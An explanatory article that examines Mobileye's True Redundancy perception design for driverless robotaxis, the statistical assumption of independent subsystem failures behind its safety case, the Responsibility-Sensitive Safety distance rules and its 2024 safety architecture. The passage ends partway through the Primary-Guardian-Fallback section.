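# Mobileye's True Redundancy and its safety case for driverless robotaxis

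## The two separate perception systems and how they differ from sensor fusion

Mobileye is an Israeli company that makes chips and software for driver-assistance systems, which brake for a pedestrian or hold a car in its lane while a human drives. Amnon Shashua co-founded it in 1999 and still runs it. Intel bought the company in 2017 for $15.3 billion and listed it on the stock market again in 2022. According to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), its chips have gone into more than 230 million vehicles, and driver assistance still brings in nearly all of its revenue, which was $1.9 billion that year.

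The company also develops Mobileye Drive, a self-driving system for robotaxis and shuttles. Its partners so far are carmakers and fleet operators, but *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027* (Popa, 2026) reports that it now wants to run a service itself. Drive aims at Level 4 on the scale maintained by the engineering body SAE, which means the vehicle drives itself within a defined area and set of conditions, without a human ready to take over. A remote operator can help with decisions such as re-routing, but the vehicle has to bring itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong.

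True Redundancy is Mobileye's name for Drive's use of two separate perception subsystems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Each subsystem builds its own world model, a complete description of the surroundings, and Mobileye wants each model to be good enough to drive on without the other. Much of the industry instead combines data from all sensors into a single world model, a practice called sensor fusion.

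### Perception, driving policy and the safety case

Perception detects what is on the road, where it is and how fast it is moving, and driving policy decides how the vehicle responds. Mobileye's safety methodology treats failures of the two differently because perception has a ground truth. Two people who look at the same scene will agree on whether there is a car ahead, so engineers can test perception offline by running recorded drives through the software and counting the errors. People may well disagree, even after a crash, on whether the vehicle should have yielded at a junction. For driving policy, Mobileye relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules that define safe distances and the proper response when someone breaches them.

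*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which introduced RSS, divides the perception errors that matter for safety into misses and ghosts. A miss is a real danger that the system fails to perceive, and a ghost is a danger it perceives where there is none. A ghost can also hurt people if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car close behind.

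To remove the driver, a company needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The usual measure is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average number of driving hours between failures of a stated kind. For perception, Mobileye counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) called for both an overall MTBF at least as good as the human record and the elimination of unreasonable risk, with the developer open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable. They gave a good reason for wanting more than the average: drunk and distracted drivers lower the human average, and a machine that only matches it could still drive recklessly in ways no careful person would.

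### What each sensor measures

The design rests on the fact that the three sensor types fail in different ways. Most of what follows comes from the 2017 paper.

| Sensor | What it measures | Where it is strong | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene, as a flat image | High resolution, colour and texture, low price; can pick out lane markings, traffic lights and a pedestrian's intentions | No direct measure of distance; low sun, bad weather, dirt on the lens |
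| Radar | Radio echoes, which give distance and speed directly | Rain, fog and darkness | Coarse detail in conventional units; false alarms from irrelevant metal objects |
| Lidar | Laser echoes, which give distance to many points | Three-dimensional shape, by day or night | Fog, heavy rain and snow; price |

Cameras have to infer depth from cues such as perspective, shading and motion. Radar measures range well, but a steel plate lying on the road can return an echo much like an obstacle's.

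Fog is a difficult case because it degrades both cameras and lidar. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replied that it causes different errors in each, since a camera in fog tends to miss objects, while a lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there when its light bounces off droplets. This is plausible, but the paper supports it only with reasoning about the physics and gives no measured error rates.

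### From two fleets to one car

The idea dates from that 2017 paper, in a slightly different form. The paper's example had three subsystems, each engineered independently and based on a different technology, and a majority vote among them decided whether a situation was dangerous. The name followed in March 2018, a week after a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Shashua (2018), in *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*, wrote that "true redundancy" must rely on independent sources of information, and that Mobileye was building one end-to-end system that used only cameras and another that used only lidar and radar. By May, the phrase had appeared in a trade press headline, *Can Mobileye Validate 'True Redundancy'?* (Yoshida, 2018).

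Going from three subsystems to two removes the option of a majority vote, so the car needs another rule for when the two disagree. Mobileye currently uses a scheme called Primary-Guardian-Fallback, in which a guardian checks the primary system's output and switches to a fallback if the output fails the check.

Mobileye ran two separate fleets of development cars to make sure that neither subsystem depended on the other, according to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020). One fleet had no radar or lidar, and the other had no cameras. In Mobileye's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Shashua described the camera car as having eight long-range cameras and four parking cameras, which fed a computer with just two of the company's EyeQ5 chips. An accompanying 40-minute unedited video shows the car driving through Jerusalem traffic.

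The video shows that a car can drive on cameras alone in a difficult city, but it shows very little about how often such a car fails, because those failures should come thousands of hours apart. There is even less public evidence for the radar and lidar car. When Mobileye (2022) announced its first prototypes with both subsystems in one vehicle that April, it noted that the earlier unedited videos had shown only camera driving.

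Roughly speaking, the cameras in the combined car feed one chain of software, and the radars and lidars feed another. Each chain independently detects road users and obstacles, estimates their positions and speeds, and produces a world model. In the 2020 description, the software then applies the RSS rules to each world model separately before combining the results.

Each chain also has some internal redundancy. The camera subsystem, for instance, detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance in a single image and by triangulating between several cameras. But both methods rely on the same cameras, so fogged lenses can impair both, which is why the system also has radar and lidar.

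Mobileye calls the camera subsystem the backbone of the car and the radar and lidar subsystem a backup. The reason is partly commercial, because the company also sells the camera subsystem on its own as a driver-assistance product called SuperVision.

### The argument with fusion

In low-level fusion, the software merges raw sensor data before it detects any objects. Mobileye objects that the sensors in such a design complement one another but cannot replace one another. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated*, Weast (2020), writing from Intel, then Mobileye's parent, gave the example of mud covering the front camera. He argued that a single chain designed around three kinds of input probably cannot make sense of the scene when one is missing. According to SlashGear's *Watch the video Mobileye says casts doubt on every other autonomous car*,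 the redundancy in fused designs is usually a second set of computing hardware, and less often a second set of some sensors. A spare computer helps if the first one fails, but not if the shared software fails to detect an object.

On Mobileye's *True Redundancy* product page, Shashua claims two advantages for the split. One is that validation takes far less data. If the two subsystems fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so each has to meet only a modest target, and an update to the camera software requires retesting only the camera subsystem. Mobileye estimates that each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of recorded driving. Its estimate for a fused system ranges from "millions" of hours in the 2020 post to hundreds of millions on the product page, which suggests that these figures are illustrative orders of magnitude rather than the results of a study.

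The other claimed advantage is that the car can keep driving when one subsystem fails, whereas a car with low-level fusion would have to stop at once. But a car running on one subsystem has lost its redundancy. Weast set the target for a single subsystem at one failure in 10,000 hours, and his figure for human drivers was one injury accident in about 50,000 hours. The two rates measure different events, since a perception failure of the kind he meant need not cause a crash. Still, they suggest that the remaining subsystem is suited to finishing the trip or reaching a safe place to stop, and poorly suited to a full day's work. A fused system may also cope with a sensor failure somewhat better than Weast supposed, because engineers can train a fused network with one sensor's data withheld at random, so that it learns to work with the rest.

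Fusion's advantage is sensitivity. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that a dark shape at the roadside at night is a person are 1 to 20 before any sensor data come in. The camera's faint image is three times as likely if a person is there as if not. The ratio is four for a weak radar echo and five for a handful of lidar points. If the sensors' errors are unrelated, the ratios multiply (3 × 4 × 5 = 60), and the odds become 60 to 20, a 75% chance of a person. The camera alone gives 3 to 20, or about 13%, and radar and lidar together give 20 to 20, or 50%. With a detection threshold of 60%, the fused system brakes for the person, but both of Mobileye's subsystems miss them.

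Mobileye could recover some of this by having each subsystem pass on its doubtful detections with a probability attached. But the final answer would then depend on both subsystems at once, which makes it harder to argue that testing each one separately is enough. Fusion can also fail here, because the blank image from a blinded camera counts as evidence against the pedestrian unless the software detects that the camera is blind.

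Mobileye concedes that sensor fusion has advantages. Shashua wrote in 2018 that fusing the sensors is good for ride comfort but bad for safety, and in 2020 that a camera-only car is much harder to build than a fused one. Outside the company, *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) treats redundancy and fusion as compatible, counting diverse redundancy, information fusion and runtime monitoring as separate pillars of a dependable design. Mobileye's own latest annual report describes True Redundancy as a "fusion of independent world-views". Both designs combine the sensors' information at some stage, and the dispute is over how late to do it.

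### The current system

Mobileye still separates its perception subsystems by sensor type. In its report for 2025, Mobileye describes separate vision and radar/lidar subsystems and lists True Redundancy among the advantages of both Drive and Chauffeur, its planned system for privately owned cars. The architecture around these subsystems has grown and now includes end-to-end neural networks as well as conventional modules.

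Mobility Engineering's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* lists 13 cameras, five imaging radars and nine lidars (three long-range and six short-range) on the ID. Buzz AD, the Volkswagen van that carries Drive. The lidars come from the Israeli company Innoviz, which Mobileye chose for Drive in 2021, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

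Mobileye has been developing its own imaging radars since 2018 as a backup to cameras in fog, in rain and at long range. An imaging radar returns a denser cloud of points than a conventional automotive radar, with height as well as direction, so it can pick out a stationary car under a bridge, for example. AEEmobility's *Mobileye* lists half a million detections per second, a field of view of 170 degrees, and detection of pedestrians and cyclists at 350 metres without a camera or lidar. These specifications do not include error rates. According to the same article, the radar replaces short-range lidar on Mobileye's platforms, but the ID. Buzz robotaxi has six short-range lidars. Mobileye's plan to use a single front lidar applies to consumer cars.

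One of the van's cameras helps identify traffic lights, according to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Mobileye assigns both subsystems the task of sensing all elements of the environment, but neither radar nor lidar can tell a red light from a green one. This limits the scheme, because only another camera or a data link to the signal can back up a camera that reads traffic lights.

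### What the two subsystems share

The two chains were separate from sensor to steering wheel in the development cars, but in the combined car they are separate only up to the world models, and even before that point they have some things in common.

Mobileye builds its road maps from data uploaded by millions of consumer cars, which detect their surroundings mostly with cameras. The 2017 design uses the map to place objects from the flat camera image in three dimensions, and Mobileye's current systems use it for lane geometry and right of way. A wrong or outdated map could therefore cause errors in both subsystems.

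**Localization.** The car has to locate itself on that map. The 2017 paper proposed using cameras for this, to avoid the expense of lidar. The development car without cameras must have had another method, but Mobileye's descriptions don't make clear whether the production car keeps one. If it doesn't, a camera failure could also cause the radar and lidar world model to place the car in the wrong lane.

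Chauffeur has two circuit boards. The primary board runs camera perception and mapping, while the secondary board runs radar and lidar perception and the software that combines the two perception systems. Losing the secondary board would therefore disable both the backup perception and the combining software. Mobileye says that Drive builds on Chauffeur's technologies but does not say that it uses the same layout. The ID. Buzz has two boards, both of the type used in Porsche's version of SuperVision. Their chips are physically separate, but a flaw in the chip design would be present on both boards.

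Both world models feed the same driving policy, which uses the same RSS rules and parameters for each. Electronics360 pointed out that braking and steering also need their own redundancy, because two correct world models don't help if the car cannot stop.

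## The reliability argument and its assumption of independence

The shared parts matter because Mobileye multiplies the failure rates of its two subsystems, which is correct only if they fail independently. The argument dates from the 2017 paper, which offered it as a way around a problem with test driving.

### The 2017 bound

Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer, so they set a target of one accident caused by the car per billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. If each car is driven 300 hours a year, checking the target directly would mean recording about 3.3 million cars for a year.

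Even a billion hours without a failure would be fairly weak evidence, because a system that fails once per billion hours on average has about a 37% chance of running that long without failing.

Mobileye's solution was a majority vote among three subsystems, so the car misses a danger only if at least two of them miss it. If each subsystem has a probability of at most *p* of a critical miss in any given hour, and the misses are independent, the probability that a particular pair both miss is at most *p*². There are three pairs, so the probability that the whole system misses is at most 3*p*².

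The paper does not assume perfect independence. It requires only "one side *c*-approximate independence", which means that for any two subsystems A and B:

P(A and B both miss) ≤ *c* × P(A misses) × P(B misses)

If *c* is 1, joint misses are no more common than they would be by chance, and if *c* is 10, they can be up to ten times as common. The condition is one-sided because only an excess of joint errors is harmful. The bound on misses becomes 3*cp*². Ghosts have the same bound, so the probability of either kind of error is at most 6*cp*². With *c* = 1 and *p* = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Each subsystem then needs about 100,000 hours of test data instead of a billion.

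The proof is correct, but the paper never estimates *c*, which could be very large. If two subsystems always failed together, *c* would be 1/*p*, or 100,000 in this example, whereas the target allows no more than about 1.7. More reliable subsystems can make up for a higher *c*. The reliability they need rises only with the square root of *c*, so if *c* is 100, each subsystem has to be ten times as reliable as it would if *c* were 1. Validating the subsystems to that level would still take far fewer than a billion hours, but setting the level requires knowing *c*.

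### Two subsystems and 100 million hours

In the simpler version, for two subsystems, Weast set a goal of 10⁷ hours between critical perception failures, reasoning that even at 10⁶ hours, a fleet of a million cars would have an accident every hour. He gave each subsystem a target of 10⁴ hours and multiplied the two targets to get 10⁸, ten times better than the goal. A fleet of 100 cars could demonstrate 10⁴ hours in a few months.

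Several of his conversions are wrong, though the errors don't affect the multiplication. He equates 10⁷ hours with one million, when it is ten million. He then converts ten million hours at 30 miles per hour to 30 billion miles instead of 300 million, which makes direct testing look a hundred times harder than it is. He also calls the result 10,000 times safer than a human driver, although his own figure for humans, 50,000 hours, gives 2,000.

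Multiplying hours by hours gives square hours, however, so the product only makes sense as a probability within a fixed window. Weast's calculation assumes a window of one hour. Each subsystem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour, so both fail in the same hour about once in 10⁸ hours.

But two failures in the same hour need not overlap. If each lasts one second and they occur at random, they overlap only about once in 180 billion hours. If each goes unnoticed for ten hours, as might happen with a misaligned sensor, they overlap about once in 5 million hours, which falls short of the goal. So even with full independence, an estimate of 10⁸ hours could be much too low or somewhat too high, depending on how long failures last.

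### What a small common cause does

If two subsystems each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and their failures are independent, the joint rate with the same one-hour window is 10⁻⁸ per hour. But if 1% of each subsystem's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as an error in the shared map, these common-cause failures occur at a rate of 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. The independent failures add only about 10⁻⁸, so the joint rate is about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the rate under independence and ten times Weast's goal. To meet the goal, the common share would have to be below 0.1%.

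Shared failures also make the system harder to improve. If the common share stays at 1%, making both subsystems ten times as reliable cuts the joint failure rate by a factor of ten, whereas it would fall by a factor of a hundred if the failures were independent.

The joint failure rate can exceed the independent figure even if the subsystems share no fault. If 1% of driving hours are difficult for every sensor, perhaps because of heavy snow, and half of each subsystem's failures occur in those hours, each subsystem has a 0.005 probability of failing in a difficult hour. Even if nothing else links their errors, the joint rate over all driving is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 25 times the independent figure.

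### How much testing each claim needs

If a test runs for *N* hours without a failure, statisticians can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 3/*N* per hour. The rule assumes that the test hours are representative of the driving the car will do.

| Claim to support | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| One subsystem fails at most once in 10⁴ hours | 3 × 10⁴ |
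| Both fail together at most once in 10⁷ hours, tested directly | 3 × 10⁷ |
| Both fail together at most once in 10⁸ hours, tested directly | 3 × 10⁸ |

The first row agrees with Mobileye's estimate of tens of thousands of hours per subsystem. Mobileye (2018) described the saving as needing the square root of a billion hours, about 32,000, instead of a billion. But these hours support only each subsystem's own failure rate. Showing that joint failures occur at a rate of at most 10⁻⁷ per hour takes a thousand times as much data, or 30 million hours, and a single joint failure during the test would raise that to about 47 million.

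Examining only the moments when one subsystem fails doesn't reduce the driving needed to verify the joint failure rate. If the cameras fail once in 10⁴ hours, a joint rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means that the radar and lidar subsystem can fail during at most one in every thousand camera failures. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 3,000 camera failures with no joint failure among them, which would take 3 × 10⁷ hours. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) similarly found in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that proving the correlation between subsystem failures low enough takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly.

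Mobileye's archive of customer driving is of limited use for finding joint failures, which can only show up in recordings from cars that carry the radars and lidars as well as cameras. The archive comes from driver-assistance cars that have covered billions of miles. Mobileye uses it to test perception offline, which is a real advantage for the camera subsystem.

### Misses, ghosts and collisions

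So far a failure has meant a miss, but the rate of ghosts depends on how the car combines the two subsystems. Mobileye now settles disagreements with its Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme, but a simpler rule shows the trade-off. Suppose either subsystem can trigger braking, and each has a miss rate and a ghost rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The car misses a danger only when both subsystems miss it, so the miss rates multiply to 10⁻⁸. It brakes for a ghost when either subsystem produces one, so the ghost rates add up to 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one ghost every 5,000 hours. If the car instead brakes only when both subsystems agree, the ghost rates multiply and the miss rates add.

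The 2017 design avoided this because it had three voters, so either kind of error required two subsystems to be wrong. With two subsystems and a fixed rule of this kind, the figure of 10⁸ hours can apply to misses or to ghosts, but not both.

Weast regarded ghosts as a matter of comfort, as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), a paper with authors from Intel Labs and Mobileye, gives this some support. By its calculations, when a car travelling at 130 km/h brakes hard for a one-second false alarm, a severe collision follows only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away, but some drivers do follow that closely. At the rate in the example, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would brake for two ghosts a day.

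Their model is mainly meant to calculate how many perception errors end in a collision. It multiplies the error rate by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a crash. When the system misses a car ahead on a highway, such situations are those where that car is slowing down, or where the gap is closing fast enough to leave less than five seconds before impact.

Oboril and colleagues took these probabilities from 150 hours of drone recordings of German highways. Cars driving at 80–100 km/h spent about 31% of their time in such situations, compared with 18% at 100–130 km/h and 12% at 130–180 km/h. Weighted by how often cars drive at each speed, the average is 19.9%, so roughly one severe miss in five leads to a collision. A goal of one severe collision in 10⁷ hours therefore allows one severe miss in about 2 million hours. For comparison, Oboril and colleagues estimate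 that human drivers on German highways have one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours.

This doesn't make Mobileye's target five times easier, because the company already counts only errors that inevitably lead to a crash. The model also assumes that perception errors and dangerous traffic are independent. Heavy rain could plausibly cause both, in which case the product would be too low.

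As a demonstration, the team ran one academic lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings. The detector had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. With each frame counted as a separate error, the model predicted a severe collision about every 25 minutes. The team expected a real car with several kinds of sensors to do far better, and the test was too small to show much about any product. It also used only one perception channel, so it provides no evidence about joint failures.

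### Do the errors coincide?

Mobileye answers doubts about independence by arguing that different sensors fail in different ways, even in fog, where cameras miss objects and lidar detects ghosts. Because the 2017 bound treats misses and ghosts separately, a miss by one sensor and a ghost from the other don't count against independence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues added that a subsystem that works poorly in fog would report danger at high speeds and so slow the car down, which makes a sudden stop less dangerous.

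The point about slowing down is good, but the division into camera misses and lidar ghosts is too simple. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in their review, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, that fog and rain also weaken the lidar signal, which can cause misses. Radar copes much better with weather, which helps Mobileye's case, but they also cite studies of water and dust on the radar's surface, and the same spray could cover a camera.

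Mobileye has also compared its subsystems to an iPhone and an Android phone, arguing that the probability of both crashing at once should be the product of their separate probabilities. That seems right for software crashes, but both phones lose their signal in a tunnel. A snowstorm or a strange object on the road seems more like the tunnel, because it could impair both subsystems at once.

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for setting out its assumptions but found the assumption of independence hard to believe. In MacSurfer's *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars*, a copy of a 2018 Ars Technica article, he argues that someone has to demonstrate independence in practice. In the same article, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid adds that the software joining the two subsystems can introduce failures of its own. Testing each subsystem separately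 would not find those failures.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested whether separately built neural networks make errors independently. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on photographs of animals and vehicles, varying the training data, the network design and the starting weights. They measured the correlation between each pair's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide.

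Networks trained on the same images had correlations of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. With separate training images, these fell to about 0.58 and 0.66. Changing the design or the starting weights made almost no difference. Penalising shared mistakes during training lowered the correlation for letters to below 0.3 but cut average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different views helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25 without any special training. This is the study's closest equivalent to separate sensors, and it supports Mobileye's choice to divide perception by sensor type instead of running two networks on the same cameras.

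It is still far from the independence that multiplying the failure rates requires. For two subsystems with the same small failure rate *p* and a correlation of ρ, the joint rate is roughly ρ*p* + *p*². A correlation of 0.01 therefore raises the joint rate as much as the 1% common cause above. In the study's most favourable scenario for proving that a car is safer than a human driver, a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. If the subsystems are independent, the number falls to 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 it is 37 billion.

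These were toy problems, as the authors acknowledge, and the networks were wrong between 9% and 34% of the time in the paired tests, so the correlation of 0.25 should not be applied to a system that fails once in 10,000 hours. But the study shows that developing systems separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

**Cameras and lidar.** More relevant figures come from Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded drives and noted which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The cameras missed 53.6% and the lidar 39.8%. If the misses were independent, both would have missed 21.3% of the objects, but in fact they both missed 31.2%. Their results by distance allow the same comparison:

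| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |

At every distance, the two detectors miss the same object more often than they would if their misses were independent, probably because some objects are hard for any sensor to detect. For example, both detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians who returned only a few lidar points.

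In the terms of the 2017 bound, *c* is about 1.5 overall and 1.8 within ten metres. These low values offer little reassurance, because *c* can't be much higher when misses are this common. If the cameras miss more than half of all objects, *c* cannot exceed 1.9 even if every lidar miss coincides with a camera miss. This upper limit rises as misses become rarer, and it is impossible to tell from these figures whether *c* would be 2 or 2,000 at the miss rates Mobileye needs.

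The detectors were also academic and didn't use radar, and Cao and colleagues counted every labelled object, including many that could never have mattered to the car. A detector may detect a missed object a moment later, so a miss in their data is very different from an error that leads to a crash. The results are evidence against strict independence, but they don't give a failure rate for True Redundancy.

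There is little evidence on how all three sensors fail together. Possenti and colleagues found that earlier work had paid little attention to combined faults. They released software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to camera, lidar and radar recordings. Researchers can use it to test what happens when faults coincide, but not to measure how often they coincide on the road.

Mobileye is well placed to answer it, but its public explanations of the multiplication contain no data on joint failures. Mobileye writes on its methodology page that separating the sensors "increases" independence, then treats the probability of a joint miss as the full product of the separate miss probabilities. Its True Redundancy page gives the hours needed to validate each subsystem but no measured rate at which both fail.

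Mobileye could not find that rate just by comparing the two world models in its cars. The recordings show a disagreement when only one subsystem misses a pedestrian, but if both miss the pedestrian, the two models show the same clear road, and it takes a human labeller, a safety driver or some other independent check to notice the mistake.

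## How perception becomes a driving decision

Two parts of Mobileye's design turn world models into steering and braking. RSS defines which actions are safe in a given world model, and Primary-Guardian-Fallback (PGF) determines which system's output the car follows when the outputs conflict.

### The safe-distance rule

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a formal rule because driving policy is hard to test. Other drivers react to what the car does, so engineers can't evaluate a new policy by replaying recorded traffic, and any change to the planning software would in principle require collecting the test miles again. They argued that simulation doesn't solve this because proving that a simulator reproduces human reactions is as hard as proving the policy safe.

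RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash. No car can guarantee that it will never be in one, since other cars can box it in and hit it. RSS formalises five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any crash you can avoid without causing another.

Under the first rule, the car behind must be able to stop even if the car in front brakes hard. The minimum safe distance *d* between them is:

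*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*B*)

If the result is negative, *d* is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Speed of the rear car | 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) |
| *w* | Speed of the front car | 13.9 m/s |
| *ρ* | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| *a* | Hardest acceleration by the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| *b* | Gentlest braking by the rear car after that | 4 m/s² |
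| *B* | Hardest braking by the front car | 8 m/s² |

The rear car covers 6.95 m during the response time at its current speed, another 0.25 m if it accelerates, and 27.75 m while braking. Subtracting the 12.08 m the front car needs to stop gives a safe distance of about 22.9 m.

If the gap is smaller than that, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and it must not start moving again while the gap is unsafe.

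The proof is by induction. The car starts in a safe situation, and every dangerous interval ends with either a safe gap or a standstill. No collision can happen during the interval as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than *B*. With several cars nearby, the software can calculate a limit for each one and apply the strictest.

RSS only sets limits, and other software plans the manoeuvres. Mobileye keeps the limits explicit because a network trained to imitate people learns common behaviour, which may be wrong. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz's *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* gives the example of stop signs, where most drivers slow down without fully stopping. Schwiger's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Mobileye is also developing a slower layer for reasoning about context, separate from the fast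 safety-critical decisions.

### What a perception error does to the rule

The proof assumes that the world model is correct. Oboril and colleagues, some of them Mobileye employees, wrote that RSS can ensure safe operation "if the perception is error-free".

Suppose the cameras place the front car 3 m too far away. The software calculates a gap of 22.9 m and treats it as safe, but the true gap is 19.9 m. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car reacts as slowly and brakes as gently as RSS allows, they collide at about 4.9 m/s, or 18 km/h.

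An error in speed can matter more. If the front car is stationary, it has no braking distance to subtract, and the safe distance rises to 35 m. Software that wrongly estimates the car's speed at 13.9 m/s would still calculate a safe distance of 22.9 m.

If perception misses a car completely, RSS has no gap to calculate and sets no limit. Placing the car in the wrong lane can have the same effect. Late detection can also cause a crash. If a stopped car first appears in the world model at a distance of 15 m, the approaching car hits it at about 29 km/h, even if it brakes at 8 m/s² after its half-second response time.

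Whether the 3 m error counts as a perception failure depends on the definition. Weast was concerned with any sensing failure that could leave the car unable to comply with the safety model, which would include this error. Mobileye's definition would exclude it because the crash is not inevitable and happens only if the front car brakes very hard at the wrong moment. Mobileye's narrower definition gives a longer MTBF for the same system.

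### Blame and the choice of parameters

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed values. The table changes one parameter at a time and leaves both cars at 50 km/h.

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 22.9 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder, instead of 4 | 13.6 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s², instead of 8 | 25.3 m |
| Response time of 1 s, instead of 0.5 s | 34.4 m |
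| No limit on the front car's braking | 35.0 m |

In the last row, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They wanted regulators to set the values because each one determines what drivers may assume about one another.

The assumptions can also be wrong. Many cars can brake at 9 or 10 m/s² on dry asphalt. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² and the rear car does only what RSS requires, they collide at about 16 km/h.

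When the 2017 paper appeared, EE Times reported that some observers asked whether safety and assigning fault were the same thing. Koopman and Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, welcomed the paper's attempt at rigour but warned against taking its assumptions for granted. Cummings added that a mathematical proof of safety differs from what test engineers mean by proving something safe. In *Paving the way toward safer roads for all*, Shashua acknowledged the related concern that RSS seems to cover only the legal side of human judgement.

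The criticism is partly unfair, because the fifth rule requires the car to avoid a crash no matter who would be at fault. It is stronger against Mobileye's statement that its driving policy will cause zero accidents, because that statement follows from how RSS defines causing an accident and from the parameter values. Human crash statistics usually include crashes regardless of blame, so a fair comparison would count every crash involving the robotaxi.

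### The 2024 safety architecture

In November 2024, Shalev-Shwartz, Moran Molnar, Ilai Granot, Almog Shany and Shashua published *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems*, which includes RSS as one part of a wider argument. According to AEEmobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the paper builds on Mobileye's two requirements: a human-level mean time between failures (MTBF) and no unreasonable risk, as judged by a disclosed standard.

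The first requirement is much looser than the 2017 target, which was to be a thousand times better than human drivers. The safety case therefore depends much more on the second requirement.

Shashua explained the approach at the CES trade show in January 2025. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* lists four kinds of error, each with its own remedy:

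| Kind of error | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Misjudging what another driver intends | RSS |
| Identifiable error | A broken sensor or corrupted memory | Functional safety (the ISO 26262 standard), which includes fault detection and spare components |
| Reproducible error | The system fails without detecting it, in a way that engineers can easily recreate on a test track | Safety of the intended functionality (ISO 21448), used to eliminate unreasonable risks |
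| "Black swan" | A rare AI failure that is hard to predict or reproduce | PGF |

Shashua's example of an unreasonable risk is a baby lying on the road. This is so rare that a car unable to detect the baby could still be safer than the human average, but people expect any driver to respond properly. His example of a reasonable risk is two tyres going flat at the same time.

Those are easy cases. It is harder to say what to expect of the car when someone in dark clothes is lying on an unlit motorway in the rain, since a careful human driver might hit them too. Disclosure lets outsiders criticise Mobileye's answer but doesn't give them a say in it. Mobileye argues on its methodology page that regulation must formally define reasonable risk, which would be better than leaving the definition to the company.

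Engineers also have to find an unreasonable risk before they can eliminate it. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) proposed separating the discovery of rare failures from fixing them, and described Meteor, an in-house AI agent for doing this. Such a tool could find many failures that engineers would not have thought of, but it cannot show that none are left.

Other companies divide the problem similarly. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives itself but needs a human ready to take over on request. The framework also covers hardware and software faults, performance limitations and gaps in the specification, and uses statistical methods to estimate the risk.

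Mobileye (2026) reported that in March 2026 the certification body TÜV SÜD recommended the company's safety management system for Level 4 after a year-long audit. The audit covered policies, processes and responsibilities, so it is not evidence of how often RSS or PGF fails.

### Primary, guardian and fallback

Three systems can settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard, by majority vote. Voting doesn't work for a lane position or a trajectory, because three systems may give three different answers. Averaging the answers can be dangerous. If one system plans to pass a parked van on the left and another on the right, the average path runs into the van.

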